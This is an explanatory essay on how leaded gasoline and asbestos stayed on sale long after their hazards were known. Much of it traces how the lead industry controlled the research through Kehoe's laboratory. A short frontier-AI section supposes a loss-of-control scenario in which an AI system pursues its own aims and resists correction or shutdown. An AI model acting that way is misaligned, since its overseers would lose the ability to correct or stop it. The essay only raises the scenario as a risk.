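# How leaded gasoline and asbestos stayed on sale for decades after their hazards were known, and whether frontier AI could follow the same course

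## The two products, their hazards and how long they were sold

Leaded gasoline was ordinary motor fuel with a small dose of tetraethyl lead (TEL), which General Motors (GM) began selling in 1923 under the name "Ethyl". Asbestos is a fibrous mineral that companies have mined on a large scale since the late nineteenth century, mainly for insulation, cement and brake linings. Chemists, doctors and factory inspectors warned about both products early, but sales of both grew for decades afterwards. The last filling stations selling leaded gasoline for cars stopped in 2021, and asbestos is still sold in much of Asia.

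### Lead in gasoline

A gasoline engine compresses a mixture of fuel and air and lights it with a spark. The flame should then spread smoothly across the cylinder. If the compression is too high for the fuel, some of the mixture gets hot enough to explode before the flame reaches it. This explosion, called engine knock, makes a metallic rattle, wastes power and can wreck the engine. Higher compression gets more work out of each gallon, so in the 1920s knock limited how powerful and economical an engine could be.

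On 9 December 1921, researchers at GM's laboratory in Dayton, Ohio, found that two to four grams of tetraethyl lead (TEL) in a gallon of gasoline stopped engine knock. Kovarik (2005), in *ETHYL*, a history of the additive, notes that other substances, including alcohol, also worked, but that a penny's worth of TEL treated a gallon. In the heat of the cylinder, TEL breaks down into fine particles of lead oxide, which interrupt the chain reactions that cause knock. Refiners added bromine and chlorine compounds to keep the lead from fouling the engine, and it left through the tailpipe as a fine dust of lead salts. By the early 1970s, American refiners were using about 200,000 tons of lead a year in gasoline.

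Lead does its damage largely by taking the place of calcium, which nerve cells and many other tissues need to work. Chen, Gazze and colleagues (2025) report in *Environmental lead risk in the 21st century* that lead circulates in the blood for about 38 days and then settles in the bones, which can release it years later, for instance during pregnancy. They also report that it crosses the placenta and the barrier that keeps many poisons out of the brain. Small children get more lead than adults do because they put dusty hands in their mouths and absorb a larger share of what they swallow.

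Large doses of lead produce obvious symptoms. Concentrated TEL caused fatal delirium in refinery workers in 1924, and children who ate flakes of lead paint had convulsions. Doctors measure exposure in micrograms of lead per decilitre of blood (µg/dL), and according to *Lead exposure and the 2010 achievement test scores of children*, symptoms in children typically become visible at about 60 µg/dL. Kovarik reports that the average American child under six had 16.5 µg/dL in the mid-1970s, typically too little for a doctor to notice any symptoms.

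Researchers discovered the harm at such levels only when they compared large groups of children. Herbert Needleman, an American psychiatrist, collected children's milk teeth, which retain lead from past exposure. In 1979 he and his colleagues showed that children with more lead in their teeth did worse on intelligence tests and behaved worse in class, although none had signs of lead poisoning. Researchers doing this kind of study can always mistake the effect of poverty for the effect of lead, but Needleman's group adjusted for social class, and later researchers found much the same pattern in other countries.

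These findings overturned the idea that lead has a threshold, a dose below which it does no harm. Robert Kehoe, the medical director of the Ethyl Corporation, had defended that idea for some forty years. Nobody has since found such a threshold. Lead seems to do more damage per microgram at low blood levels than at higher ones. *Lead exposure from general aviation emissions in the UK* cites a study of young children in which the first 10 µg/dL lowered IQ by an estimated 7.4 points and the next 20 by only another 2.5. American health authorities now act when a child's blood lead reaches 3.5 µg/dL. Chen and colleagues estimate that the level before industrialisation was 0.016 µg/dL.

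### Asbestos

Asbestos is a trade name for six silicate minerals that split into thin, strong fibres, three of which mattered commercially. Chrysotile, or white asbestos, has curly fibres and has always dominated the market. Amosite (brown) and crocidolite (blue) have straight, needle-like fibres. Asbestos fibres do not burn, conduct little heat and resist many chemicals, and workers can spin them into cloth or mix them into cement. Builders wanted them for roofing sheets, pipes and fireproofing. Shipyards wanted them because steamships are full of boilers and hot pipes, and crews cannot easily escape a fire at sea. Men cut and fitted the insulation in closed compartments thick with dust.

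The danger lies in fibres fine enough to reach the depths of the lung. The body's scavenger cells try to swallow them and fail, since the longer fibres are bigger than the cells, and the inflammation that follows can go on for years. Three diseases result:

- Asbestosis is a scarring of the lungs that leaves the patient more and more short of breath. It mostly follows years of heavy exposure and usually appears ten to twenty years or more after the first exposure.
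- Lung cancer typically appears after twenty to thirty years. Smoking and asbestos together raise the risk far more than either does alone.
- Mesothelioma is a cancer of the lining of the lung or abdomen, and is rare in people who never breathed asbestos. It typically takes thirty to forty years to appear, sometimes more than fifty, and can follow quite light exposure.

Latency is the time between exposure to a hazard and the harm it causes. An insulator who started work in a shipyard at twenty could have retired before his mesothelioma appeared. During his working years, his employer could look around the yard and see men who seemed healthy.

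Chrysotile clears from the lung faster than the needle-like types of asbestos, and most researchers think it is a less potent cause of mesothelioma. Its producers have based their defence on that difference. The World Health Organization (WHO)'s International Agency for Research on Cancer nevertheless classes every type of asbestos, including chrysotile, as a cause of cancer in humans.

### From the first warning to the last sale

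Warnings about leaded gasoline began before it went on sale. Needleman and Gee's *Lead in petrol 'makes the mind give way'* describes how Mansfield Clark, a chemistry professor who knew of wartime research on tetraethyl lead as a weapon, wrote to the US Public Health Service in 1922 that lead dust would probably hang low over busy streets. The Surgeon General raised the concern with GM, whose chemist Thomas Midgley replied that the company had considered it seriously but had no experimental data. In 1925 the Yale physiologist Yandell Henderson correctly predicted that the poisoning would come on so slowly that nearly everyone would be using leaded gasoline before the public and the government noticed.

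The first major official finding favoured the industry. In January 1926, a committee of medical experts told the Surgeon General that it saw "no good grounds" for a ban for the time being, though it warned that wider use might change that conclusion and asked for more research. New York City, Philadelphia and New Jersey had stopped sales after the refinery deaths, but those bans did not last. National limits came only on 28 November 1973, when the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) ordered refiners to cut the lead in gasoline in yearly steps. EPA (1973) put the total cut at 60 to 65 percent and the cost at less than a tenth of a cent per gallon. Bridbord and Hanson, who drafted the rule as young officials, write in *A Personal Perspective on the Initial Federal Health-Based Regulation to Remove Lead* (2009) that the agency formally issued it on 6 December, with a finding that lead from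 cars endangers public health.

Leaded fuel still made up 0.6 percent of American gasoline sales in 1995, and the legal ban took effect on 1 January 1996 (EPA 1996). Kovarik's introduction dates the end of American sales to 1986, but that was the year the lead limit fell to a tenth of a gram per gallon.

| Leaded gasoline | Date | Years since first warning |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | October 1922: Clark's letter to the Public Health Service | – |
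| First sale | February 1923 | less than 1 |
| First official finding | January 1926: "no good grounds" for a ban | 3 |
| First serious restriction, with the first official finding of danger | November–December 1973: EPA limits | 51 |
| US ban | January 1996, for road vehicles | 73 |
| Present world status | No road sales since July 2021; small aircraft still burn leaded fuel | 98 (to July 2021) |

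The last date comes from the UN Environment Programme (UNEP) article *Era of leaded petrol over, eliminating a major threat* (2021), which names Algeria as the last country to switch to unleaded. When UNEP began its campaign in 2002, 117 countries were still using leaded fuel.

Factories were already using asbestos when the warnings began. Lucy Deane, one of Britain's first women factory inspectors, described the harm from asbestos dust in her report for 1898 and noted that the particles looked sharp and jagged under a microscope. In the United States, Frederick Hoffman, a statistician at the Prudential insurance company, wrote in 1918 that life insurers generally refused to cover asbestos workers. The first official finding came in 1930, when Edward Merewether, a medical inspector, and Charles Price, an engineer, reported to the British government that about a quarter of the 363 asbestos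 workers they had examined had scarred lungs. Britain imposed dust controls on part of the industry in 1931. The United States set its first general federal limit on workers' exposure to asbestos in 1971.

| Asbestos | Date | Years since first warning |
|---|---|---|
| First warning | 1898: Deane's report, Britain | – |
| First official finding | 1930: Merewether and Price, Britain | 32 |
| First serious restriction | 1931: dust controls, Britain | 33 |
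| | 1971: workplace exposure limits, United States | 73 |
| US ban | March 2024: EPA rule; imports of raw fibre stop in May, and the last permitted uses end by 2037 | 126 |
| Present world status | Mines still operate in Russia, China, Kazakhstan and Brazil | 128 (to 2026) |

The British inspector's report arguably did not alert American officials, so the count could start from Hoffman's remark instead. That gives 53 years to the first American limit, close to the 51 years for lead. Neither product was in decline throughout that half-century. *Asbestos*, the yearly summary from the US Geological Survey (USGS), reports that American asbestos consumption reached its record of 803,000 tons in 1973 (Flanagan, 2026). The lead content of American gasoline peaked in the same year.

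The United States used an estimated 50 tons of raw asbestos in 2025, all from stockpiles and all in chlorine plants. Flanagan notes that court proceedings may still change the final dates. He estimates world consumption at 930,000 tons, mostly in cement pipe, roofing sheets and other building materials in Asia. India, China, Russia and Indonesia are among the main users. Brazil's supreme court has upheld a ban on mining and use, but the country's only producer exported an estimated 150,000 tons.

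The published world total for 2025, 960,000 tons, is probably too low. Flanagan puts Russian output that year at 310,000 tons. Kazan-Allen, who campaigns for a worldwide ban, points out in *A Peek behind Russia's Asbestos Curtain* (2026) that Russian mines averaged about 715,000 tons a year over the five years before 2024, and she quotes an unnamed informant who says newer data show no such fall. An anonymous source is weak evidence, but this claim is the opposite of what a campaigner would like to report. If Russian output did stay at its usual level, the world total for 2025 was nearer 1.4 million tons. That would be at the top of the range for annual consumption over the previous decade in USGS's *Asbestos* (2025), 1.1 to 1.4 million tons, and would mean that use has hardly fallen since 2015.

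### Estimates of the harm

The figures all come from models, because most of the victims cannot be counted individually. A heart attack that lead helped to cause looks like any other heart attack, and nobody knows what a particular child would have scored on a test without exposure to lead.

McFarland, Hauer and Reuben (2022), in *Half of US population exposed to adverse lead levels in early childhood*, give the most detailed estimate of the intelligence lost to lead in the United States. They used blood measurements from 11,616 children in national surveys between 1976 and 2016. For 1940 to 1975, which no national survey covers, they inferred blood lead from leaded gasoline sales. They then multiplied the number of people at each level by the IQ loss that earlier studies had linked to it. They estimated that Americans alive in 2015 had lost 824 million IQ points, an average of 2.6 per person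 and 5.9 for those born between 1966 and 1970, and that more than 170 million had childhood levels above 5 µg/dL, give or take 2.8 million. The IQ total is less certain than that margin suggests, because it also depends on the assumed loss per microgram and on the inferred levels before 1976. It also includes losses from lead in paint and pipes, although gasoline was the largest source for most of the period.

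Estimates of how many people lead exposure killed in 2019 differ by a factor of six. WYSO's *A new study says the global toll of lead exposure* (2023), an NPR report, compares them. Researchers on the Global Burden of Disease project, which tracks causes of death worldwide, attributed about 850,000 deaths to lead, counting only deaths that lead caused by raising blood pressure. Their preliminary figure for the next edition was 1.57 million. Bjorn Larsen and Ernesto Sánchez-Triana, in work partly funded by the World Bank, included other routes, such as hardening of the arteries, and estimated 5.5 million deaths. They also estimated that children under five lost 765 million IQ points that year.

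The low figure leaves out known kinds of damage. The high one applies a model built on American data to countries where blood measurements are often missing, as MDedge's *Lead exposure still global health burden* notes. Michael Brauer, who led the lead estimates for the Global Burden of Disease, doubts the 5.5 million figure but agrees that the harm to adults has had too little attention. Even the lower method produces a wide range. *Trends in global burden of diseases attributable to lead exposure* (Zhou, Huang and colleagues, 2022) gives 530,000 deaths for 1990, with a range from 310,000 to 770,000. A million or more deaths a year seems a reasonable estimate, though the upper limit is uncertain. Some of those deaths are due to lead from cookware, batteries and old paint rather than gasoline.

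UNEP says the end of leaded gasoline prevents more than 1.2 million early deaths a year. This often-repeated figure is a comparison with what would have happened if countries had kept the fuel, and UNEP's announcement gives no range for it.

The WHO estimates that exposure to asbestos at work kills more than 200,000 people a year. These deaths are somewhat easier to estimate, because mesothelioma has few other causes. Modellers use a country's death rate from mesothelioma to gauge roughly how much asbestos its workers once breathed, and from that they work out how many lung cancers to expect. The method is weakest where doctors seldom diagnose mesothelioma, including in several of the countries that now use the most asbestos. Because asbestos diseases take decades to develop, today's deaths reflect exposures in the 1980s and 1990s, and most of the illness among people who install asbestos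 roofing this year will appear after 2045.

### Frontier AI

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the companies that build them, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Some of the harms people fear would build up gradually, as lead did. These include lost jobs, a public that no longer knows which information to trust, and growing dependence on systems that few people understand. Other harms could arrive within days, for example if someone used a model to help make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The most extreme is loss of control, in which an AI system pursues its own aims and its operators can no longer correct it or shut it down. The makers of TEL and asbestos kept selling their products for half a century after the first warnings, and the victims fell ill slowly or without visible symptoms. Whether AI companies could do the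 same depends on how much the products stayed on sale because of what the manufacturers did, and how much because the harm was slow.

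## How one industry-funded laboratory set the science of lead

A group of American historians and scientists argue that the manufacturers kept leaded gasoline on sale by controlling the research agenda. In their account, the companies decided which questions scientists studied, who studied them, what access they had, and what was published. The main figures are David Rosner, Gerald Markowitz, William Kovarik, William Graebner and Jerome Nriagu. They blame four companies that acted together on this product: GM; the chemical firm DuPont, which owned part of GM; Standard Oil of New Jersey; and the Ethyl Corporation, which the other three formed in 1924 to make and sell TEL.

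Most of the historians' evidence consists of private letters. *A 'Gift of God'?*, by Rosner and Markowitz, relies on government files in the National Archives. Kovarik's *The Ethyl Controversy* (1993) draws on 80 feet of papers from the office of Thomas Midgley, the GM chemist behind tetraethyl lead. Those papers opened to researchers only in 1992. In a later introduction, Kovarik adds that Ethyl's successor companies still withhold documents, so the record of what the companies knew is incomplete.

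The historians have interests of their own. Rosner (2026) discloses that he testifies for plaintiffs in lawsuits over lead and asbestos, and Kovarik wrote two books on alcohol fuels before studying the history of leaded gasoline. Ethyl said a magazine article based on Kovarik's research gave a distorted interpretation of documents that had long been public. But the letters are dated and signed, and readers can judge them without trusting the historians who found them.

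### Private warnings and a government contract

GM's researchers heard about the danger from several scientists besides Mansfield Clark, whose 1922 letter prompted the Surgeon General's inquiry. According to Kovarik, Robert Wilson of MIT, Reid Hunt of Harvard and Yandell Henderson of Yale wrote to Midgley or to his superior, Charles Kettering, GM's head of research. So did Charles Kraus, a chemist who had worked on TEL for years. Kraus called it "a creeping and malicious poison" and said it had killed a member of his dissertation committee.

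In March 1923, a month after leaded gasoline first went on sale, Midgley told Kettering that the additive could win GM a fifth of the gasoline market and earn it 3 cents a gallon, or about $36 million a year.

The Public Health Service passed up an early chance to do its own research on leaded gasoline. An assistant surgeon general wanted experiments, but the director of the division that would have run them objected that they might take a year. He thought ordinary use of the fuel would show whether it was dangerous, and that the Service should get its data from the industry. The Surgeon General later said the Service had no money for such a study.

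GM saw that nobody would believe a purely private study, and so it paid the US Bureau of Mines, a federal agency, to do one. Kettering asked the Bureau to give out no press or progress reports during the work, because newspapers might print scare headlines. Rosner and Markowitz trace how the terms then tightened:

- In September 1923, the first agreement left the Bureau fairly free to report its final conclusions.
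- In June 1924, GM obtained the right to see every manuscript before publication "for comment and criticism".
- In August 1924, Ethyl asked for "comment, criticism, and approval", and the Bureau agreed.

The last word gave a company a veto over the research the United States government published. Bureau staff had already stopped writing "lead" in their internal letters and used the brand name "Ethyl". The superintendent of the Pittsburgh station explained that this would do less damage if the letters leaked, since the word "lead" tended to prejudice people. The companies ignored the agreed silence when it suited them. In July 1924, months before the Bureau published anything, the company chemist Graham Edgar told the American Medical Association that the results would show no danger of lead poisoning from exhaust.

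The contract may have influenced the work less directly, through the choice of experiment and the timing of publication, since Rosner and Markowitz do not point to a particular finding that Ethyl deleted. The Bureau exposed animals to exhaust from engines burning leaded gasoline. Alice Hamilton of Harvard, the country's leading authority on workplace lead poisoning, objected that the staff kept the cages well ventilated and did not let lead dust build up as it would in a street or garage. Henderson had refused an offer to study TEL for GM because he wanted more freedom than the company would allow.

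### The deaths of 1923–24

Concentrated TEL is far more dangerous than gasoline treated with it. Factory workers absorbed TEL through the skin and breathed its vapour. They made it in batches, and between stages they had to open the reaction vessels and press half-molten lead through grates with shovels and boots. In September 1924, DuPont engineers visited a new Standard Oil plant at Bayway, in Elizabeth, New Jersey, and found its precautions "grossly inadequate".

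The Bayway workers began to collapse a month later. They had violent spasms, snatched at insects that were not there and attacked the people around them, and hospital staff put several in straitjackets. A supervisor told reporters that the men had probably gone insane from working too hard. Five died between 26 and 30 October. Reporters then learned of earlier deaths at two other plants, and historians still disagree on the numbers:

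- At Bayway, Rosner and Markowitz count five dead and 35 seriously ill out of 49 workers. Kovarik counts seven dead and 33 in hospital. Both counts add up to forty men, so two of the sick probably died later.
- At DuPont's plant in Deepwater, New Jersey, the Workers' Health Bureau, a labour group, counted four dead, the *New York Times* eight, and Kovarik ten. The *Times* also found more than 300 cases of poisoning in two years.
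- At GM's plant in Dayton, both accounts give at least two dead.

The totals therefore range from 11 to 19. Needleman (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe*, puts the figure at 13 to 15. Most of the disagreement concerns Deepwater, where a local editor told the *Times* that DuPont suppressed news about the lead plant and that his paper had to rely on workers' accounts.

On 30 October, Midgley met reporters at Standard Oil's headquarters in New York. He washed his hands in TEL, sniffed the bottle and said that the men had come to harm because they ignored instructions. He did not mention that he had taken a long holiday in Florida the year before to recover from lead poisoning. GM told the government it was time to publish, and the Bureau of Mines issued its findings the next day. It called the danger of lead building up in the streets "seemingly remote", and the *Times* reported in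 its headline that there was no peril to the public.

Other scientists attacked the report at once. Cecil Drinker, who edited the *Journal of Industrial Hygiene*, told the report's main author that it was inadequate as an investigation of a public health problem. Henderson pointed out that the Bureau admitted garage workers would face about the same hazard as painters, which would alarm anyone who had seen lead poisoning in painters. Hubert Work, the cabinet secretary responsible for the Bureau, conceded the following spring that the public had mistaken a progress report for a final one.

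After the deaths, New York City, New York State and many smaller places banned sales of leaded gasoline, and the city kept its ban for more than three years.

The companies also had help from Emery Hayhurst, a respected hygienist at the Ohio health department. In early 1925 he wrote an unsigned editorial in the *American Journal of Public Health* saying that reports from health officials confirmed the "complete safety" of leaded gasoline for the public. He sat on the journal's editorial committee and, without readers' knowledge, was also a paid consultant to Ethyl. He secretly sent the government the Workers' Health Bureau's criticisms of the Bureau of Mines study so that officials could prepare a reply. Rosner recounts that the journal's editors learned about Hayhurst in 1985, from an article Rosner wrote with Markowitz, and printed what amounted to an apology.

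### The conference of May 1925

The Surgeon General called a national conference for 20 May 1925. According to the U.S. Public Health Service's *The Use of Tetraethyl Lead Gasoline in Its Relation to Public Health* (1926), distribution of tetraethyl lead had already stopped on 5 May. The delegates only endorsed a decision that Ethyl had already made, although Rosner and Markowitz describe the suspension as a victory that critics won at the conference. Nriagu (1998), in *Clair Patterson and Robert Kehoe's Paradigm of "Show Me the Data"*, calls the suspension a masterful piece of public relations. Some drivers in south-western Ohio kept using leaded gasoline during the suspension, and sales resumed in June 1926, after about thirteen months.

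More than a hundred people from industry, government, labour and the universities attended the conference. The U.S. Public Health Service's *Proceedings of a Conference* (1925) records the Surgeon General's opening statement that no federal law would let him act against TEL even if the delegates found it harmful. He added that he would not need one, because he had assurances that the matter would then settle itself. Those assurances can only have come from the companies.

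Frank Howard, who spoke for Ethyl, called TEL an "apparent gift of God" that would save petroleum, and asked whether the country should give it up because some animals had died in some experiments. Grace Burnham of the Workers' Health Bureau answered that it had been no gift of God for the 11 men it had killed and the 149 it had poisoned. Henderson and Hamilton wanted the companies to prove the fuel safe before they sold it, but most of the health officials present thought it unfair to ban a useful product without firm evidence that it had hurt the public.

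### The claim that nothing else would stop knock

The companies' defence depended heavily on Midgley's claim, made to the American Chemical Society in April 1925, that as far as science knew, no other available material could do what TEL did for engines. If he was right, banning TEL would have meant giving up efficient engines.

Midgley knew that other substances reduced knock. In a 1922 paper that Kettering approved, he wrote that alcohol, benzene and related compounds had been "known for some time" to do so, and that other countries widely used alcohol as motor fuel. In a letter to Kettering that year, he called alcohol the fuel of the future. A blend with 10 to 20 percent alcohol stopped knock as well as TEL did. A week before the conference, the US Commerce Department reported that some two dozen industrial countries routinely used such fuel.

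Kettering chose his words more carefully at the conference. He admitted that alcohols and benzene-like compounds allowed high compression without knock, but said that GM could not get the same result with most ordinary gasoline. Kovarik remarks that nobody asked Kettering why refiners could not mix these compounds into gasoline. Standard Oil was already doing so. Howard wrote to Kettering in September 1925, four months after defending TEL in Washington, that blends with benzene were "equal or superior" to Ethyl gasoline in resisting knock. He added that Standard's own blend sold so well around Baltimore and Washington that the company could not replace it with Ethyl.

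The conference never looked into any of this. According to the *New York World*, the organisers had set aside four or five days and planned to hear from inventors of rival additives. At the last minute they decided that alternatives were outside the conference's task, and they closed it after one day.

Midgley's own papers prove that his claim was false. But even historians who condemn the companies disagree about whether an alternative could have replaced TEL nationwide at a similar price. Rosner and Markowitz wrote in 1989 that TEL had made possible the automobile as we know it. Kovarik thinks they took the industry's word for it.

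Alcohol and TEL were not far apart in price. Ford, GM's main rival, told a member of the government's committee that alcohol cost 10 to 20 cents a gallon to make. The alcohol in a gallon of blended fuel would then have cost between 1 and 4 cents, compared with a penny for TEL, and it would have replaced some of the gasoline. Supply was a bigger obstacle. Midgley's profit estimate implies that Americans were buying about 6 billion gallons of gasoline a year, so replacing all of it with a 10 percent blend would have taken 600 million gallons of alcohol a year. Benzene blends and better refining could have met part of the need, but nobody in government asked how much.

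### The committee's study and its exposure estimate

The delegates asked the Surgeon General to appoint seven medical and scientific authorities, to pay for their inquiry entirely from public funds, and to have an answer by 1 January if possible. The committee included men from outside the industry, among them Reid Hunt, who had warned GM in 1922, and David Edsall of Harvard, who had criticised the Bureau of Mines report. Mansfield Clark took charge of the chemical analyses.

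They had about seven months. The investigators decided that new volunteers would give them too little time, and looked for people who had already used leaded gasoline for as long as possible. They found them around Dayton and Cincinnati, where Ethyl had gone on sale early, and examined 252 men in five groups:

| Group | Number of men |
|---|---|
| Drivers using ordinary gasoline | 36 |
| Drivers using leaded gasoline | 77 |
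| Garage and filling-station workers handling ordinary gasoline | 21 |
| Garage and filling-station workers handling leaded gasoline | 57 |
| Factory workers exposed to lead dust | 61 |

The factory workers served as a check on the method, because a clean result for the drivers would mean nothing if the doctors could not detect lead in the workers. The doctors tested the men's blood, measured lead in their faeces and compared the strength of their wrists and fingers, because lead poisoning weakens the muscles that straighten the hand. They found some speckling of the red blood cells, a known effect of lead, but none of the usual outward signs of poisoning.

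The design was a sensible way to detect an illness that appears in men within about two years. But the investigators examined no women or children, and because leaded gasoline was still new, none of their subjects had breathed its exhaust for long.

The committee also depended on Ethyl's data to estimate how much lead ordinary people would breathe. Edgar had run an engine on leaded gasoline in the company's laboratory. When 70 percent of the lead did not appear in the exhaust, he concluded that it "must have remained in the engine". Half of the rest was in the crankcase oil, leaving 15 percent to be released into the street. Hunt used these figures to make what he called a "very tentative" estimate of 0.02 micrograms of lead per cubic metre of city air (µg/m³), far below any level that doctors thought dangerous.

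The mistake was to assume that lead deposited in an engine stays there. Lead builds up at first, but the layer cannot keep growing, and it soon flakes off and leaves through the tailpipe about as fast as it forms. The Bureau of Mines had mentioned such scale coming out of motors a year earlier. Kovarik believes Edgar must have understood this, though he cites no letter in which Edgar admits it.

In 1961 the Public Health Service finally measured the air in Los Angeles, Cincinnati and Philadelphia and found between 1.4 and 25 µg/m³ of lead, assuming that Kovarik's text says milligrams by mistake and means micrograms. That is 70 to 1,250 times Hunt's figure. Edgar's test cannot explain most of the gap, because Hunt's estimate would have been less than seven times higher even if he had assumed that all the lead escaped instead of 15 percent. The rest must come from Hunt's other assumptions and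 the growth of traffic over 35 years.

When the committee decided against a ban in January 1926, it warned that longer exposure might still cause chronic disease "of a less obvious character". It wrote that the investigation "must not be allowed to lapse" and urged the Surgeon General to ask Congress for money to continue it. The committee's defenders argue that it read thin evidence honestly. Rosner and Markowitz reply that by agreeing to answer a long-term question in seven months, the members made sure that the industry would face no interruption.

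The Public Health Service did not fund further investigation, and newspapers and trade journals reported the committee's finding of no immediate danger as evidence that leaded gasoline was safe. Robert Kehoe, Ethyl's medical consultant, argued that, given this finding, the industry should pay for further studies and the Service should supervise them. In 1928 he published the first of these studies and reported no evidence of a hazard.

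### Kehoe's laboratory

Kettering had hired Kehoe, a thirty-year-old who taught physiology at the University of Cincinnati, in May 1924 to make the TEL plants safer. Kehoe improved conditions there considerably. The industry then built him a laboratory at the university, the Kettering Laboratory, and paid for most of its research. Nriagu reports that the industry also paid Kehoe's salary, except for one dollar a year from the university. Kehoe directed the laboratory while he was Ethyl's medical director, and he became president of several professional societies.

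For about forty years he defended four claims:

1. Lead in the body is natural.
2. The body has ways of coping with it.
3. Below a certain threshold it does no harm.
4. The public's exposure is far below that threshold.

Kehoe based his first claim, that lead was a normal part of the human body, on early blood tests at the Dayton plant. His comparison group was workers who did not handle tetraethyl lead, and he found lead in them too. Critics said that anyone working in a lead plant would have lead in his blood. Kehoe then tested farmers in a village outside Mexico City, far from heavy traffic, and found lead again. The villagers cooked in and ate from pottery that contained lead. Kehoe measured the lead in the dishes himself but, according to Needleman, dismissed the finding.

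For the second and third claims, he ran balance experiments. Volunteers ate food or breathed air containing a measured dose of lead, in some cases for years, and his staff compared the lead they took in with the lead they excreted. He reported that the two amounts usually became equal after a time, and took this as proof that the body could handle a steady dose. He also looked for the level at which a doctor could first detect poisoning. These studies produced blood-lead thresholds of 80 µg/dL for adults and 60 µg/dL for children, which doctors used for diagnosis until 1980. They also produced a supposedly safe level for lead in air of about 100 µg/m³.

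Kehoe's thresholds were a fair guide to visible poisoning, but his experiments could not detect any other kind. A person who excretes as much lead as he takes in each day still has a constant amount in his blood and a large store in his bones, and a researcher cannot tell from this balance what the lead is doing to his nerves. Kehoe counted as harm only what a doctor could find in a physical examination. He would have missed a loss of a few IQ points, because no one can see it in an individual and he had no lead-free group to compare his subjects with. His thresholds for children were also doubtful, since small children absorb a larger share of the lead they swallow than adults do. Nedrelow's *Using ToxicDocs in the Classroom*, a student's account of Kehoe's papers, reports that Kehoe assumed children absorbed lead at the same rate as adults, and that this assumption held back research on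 children into the 1970s.

The threshold mattered more than the committee's faulty estimate of exposure. Even the dirtiest air that the Public Health Service measured in 1961 held only a quarter of the lead that Kehoe considered safe. So even if the committee had estimated exposure correctly in 1926, doctors who believed in a threshold near that level would still have thought the exposure harmless.

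Kehoe had also set the rule for settling disputes at the 1925 conference. He promised that the companies would stop distribution "from that moment" if anyone showed an actual hazard, but said they would not give up so valuable a material on the basis of opinion. Nriagu calls this the "show me the data" paradigm and takes much of his analysis from the historian Alan Loeb.

The rule favored the companies whether or not lead was harmful, because sales continued while the research went on. If the fuel was harmful, the public would go on breathing lead until someone proved it, which could take decades with a slow poison. Proof required data, and Kehoe's laboratory produced nearly all of it. He once told the university's president that the laboratory was "the only source of new information on this subject". If an outsider did produce a worrying result, the industry could point to the gaps that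 every study has and ask for more research.

Some critics wanted to reverse the burden of proof. Dr Touart, who had treated 39 of the Bayway men at a New York hospital, told the conference that leaded gasoline was under suspicion and should stay off the market until someone showed that it was not poisonous. Supporters of lead replied that nobody can prove a substance absolutely safe. As late as 1975 one of them, J. F. Cole, wrote that ignorance of lead's effects was a reason for more research but not for strict limits.

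Graebner judged that the industry dominated the subject so completely that Kehoe's ideas remained the basis for understanding lead. The government had helped by leaving the research to the industry in 1922 and again in 1926. According to Kovarik, the industry also acted against at least one rival, the physician Randolph Byers, who in 1943 found behaviour problems in twenty children who had had lead poisoning. Lead industry officials offered him research money and threatened to sue when he refused it, and he did not continue the work.

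### Clair Patterson

Clair Patterson, a geochemist at the California Institute of Technology with no training in medicine, was the first scientist to challenge Kehoe successfully. He had been trying to find the age of the Earth from the lead that uranium leaves behind as it decays, but his samples kept showing too much lead. He traced the excess to the air, the water, his chemicals and even his own hair, and built a laboratory with filtered air and purified water to keep the contamination out.

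Patterson realised that other researchers had been measuring contamination from their own laboratories. Kehoe and his colleagues had found lead in everyone they tested, partly because everyone had been exposed and partly because the researchers' instruments and reagents contained it. Patterson accepted that the levels they called "normal" were typical, but denied that they were natural, by which he meant the levels people had carried before they began to mine and smelt lead.

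In 1965 Patterson estimated in the *Archives of Environmental Health* that Americans carried about 100 times the natural amount of lead in their bodies. The air of their cities held more than 1 µg/m³, some 2,000 times the natural level, which he put at 0.0005 µg/m³. He concluded that the average American was suffering "severe chronic lead insult". Kehoe had argued that humans were adapted to lead, but Patterson answered that a few thousand years of mining was too short a time for such a defence to evolve.

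His measurements were much stronger than his medical conclusion. He had shown that people carried far more lead than their ancestors, but he had not examined anyone for harm. He reasoned that an organism responds to a poison by degrees, so visible poisoning must be the extreme end of a range of effects, many of which a doctor would miss. Later research confirmed this, but in 1965 it was still an inference.

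The journal's editor sent the manuscript to Kehoe for review. Kehoe called it "an example of how wrong one can be" and described the author as woefully ignorant, but he recommended publication so that other scientists could face and demolish its errors. He controlled the research so fully that he could have tried to block the paper, but he seems to have been too confident to think he needed to.

Both men testified in June 1966 before Senator Edmund Muskie's subcommittee on air and water pollution. Kehoe said he had more experience in the field "than anyone else alive" and saw no evidence that the public was taking in more lead from the air than in 1937. Muskie asked how that could be when traffic had grown. Kehoe replied that the air in Cincinnati had become cleaner since the war. Needleman notes that Kehoe's staff took a larger share of their samples near factories in the early years than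 later, which may account for the whole decline.

Patterson testified a week later. He cited figures from a separate air-sampling network that showed lead levels rising in the same city. He said that people in cities had 0.17 parts per million of lead in their blood, compared with 0.11 elsewhere. He also attacked the Public Health Service for working with the lead industry on its three-city study, calling such cooperation a violation of the agency's duty.

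By Patterson's own account, visitors from Ethyl came to him after his challenge and offered research money for results that would favour their cause. He responded with a lecture on how later scientists would show that they were poisoning people. The Public Health Service and the American Petroleum Institute then did not renew their contracts with him, and some of his university's trustees tried to have him dismissed. Needleman's source for this is a 1992 letter from Patterson, so the evidence for the motives behind the lost contracts is Patterson's word alone, given more than twenty years later. Patterson found other funding, and his team then measured lead in the Greenland ice, where each year's snow leaves its own layer, and confirmed that the pollution was recent and man-made.

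The industry continued to influence official science after the hearings. In 1970 the EPA asked the National Research Council, which advises the government, to review the evidence on lead in the air. The Council left out Patterson and three other scientists who had warned about lead, and used Kehoe and several employees of DuPont and Ethyl as consultants. A DuPont scientist was assigned the section on disease in adults. The reviewers found no conclusive evidence that air with less than 2 µg/m³ of lead raised the amount in people's blood, and the industry advertised this as further evidence that leaded gasoline was safe. When the Council reviewed the subject again in 1980, it put Patterson on the committee and printed his dissent as a chapter.

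### Needleman and the charges against him

Patterson had left open whether ordinary exposure did measurable harm. Herbert Needleman designed his 1979 study to answer that question. According to Kovarik, he studied milk teeth from 2,500 primary school children. His team allowed for social class and other family circumstances, and found that every measure of school performance fell as lead levels rose. Needleman could detect these differences because he compared many children and tested how they thought and behaved, whereas Kehoe had looked for signs of illness in a few adults.

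This kind of study cannot prove cause the way an experiment can, and the lead industry's scientists always pointed to another factor that the researchers had not adjusted for. In 1982 one scientist who worked with the industry accused Needleman of manipulating his data. A scientific advisory council at the EPA eventually dismissed the charge, and the agency upheld his study as pioneering.

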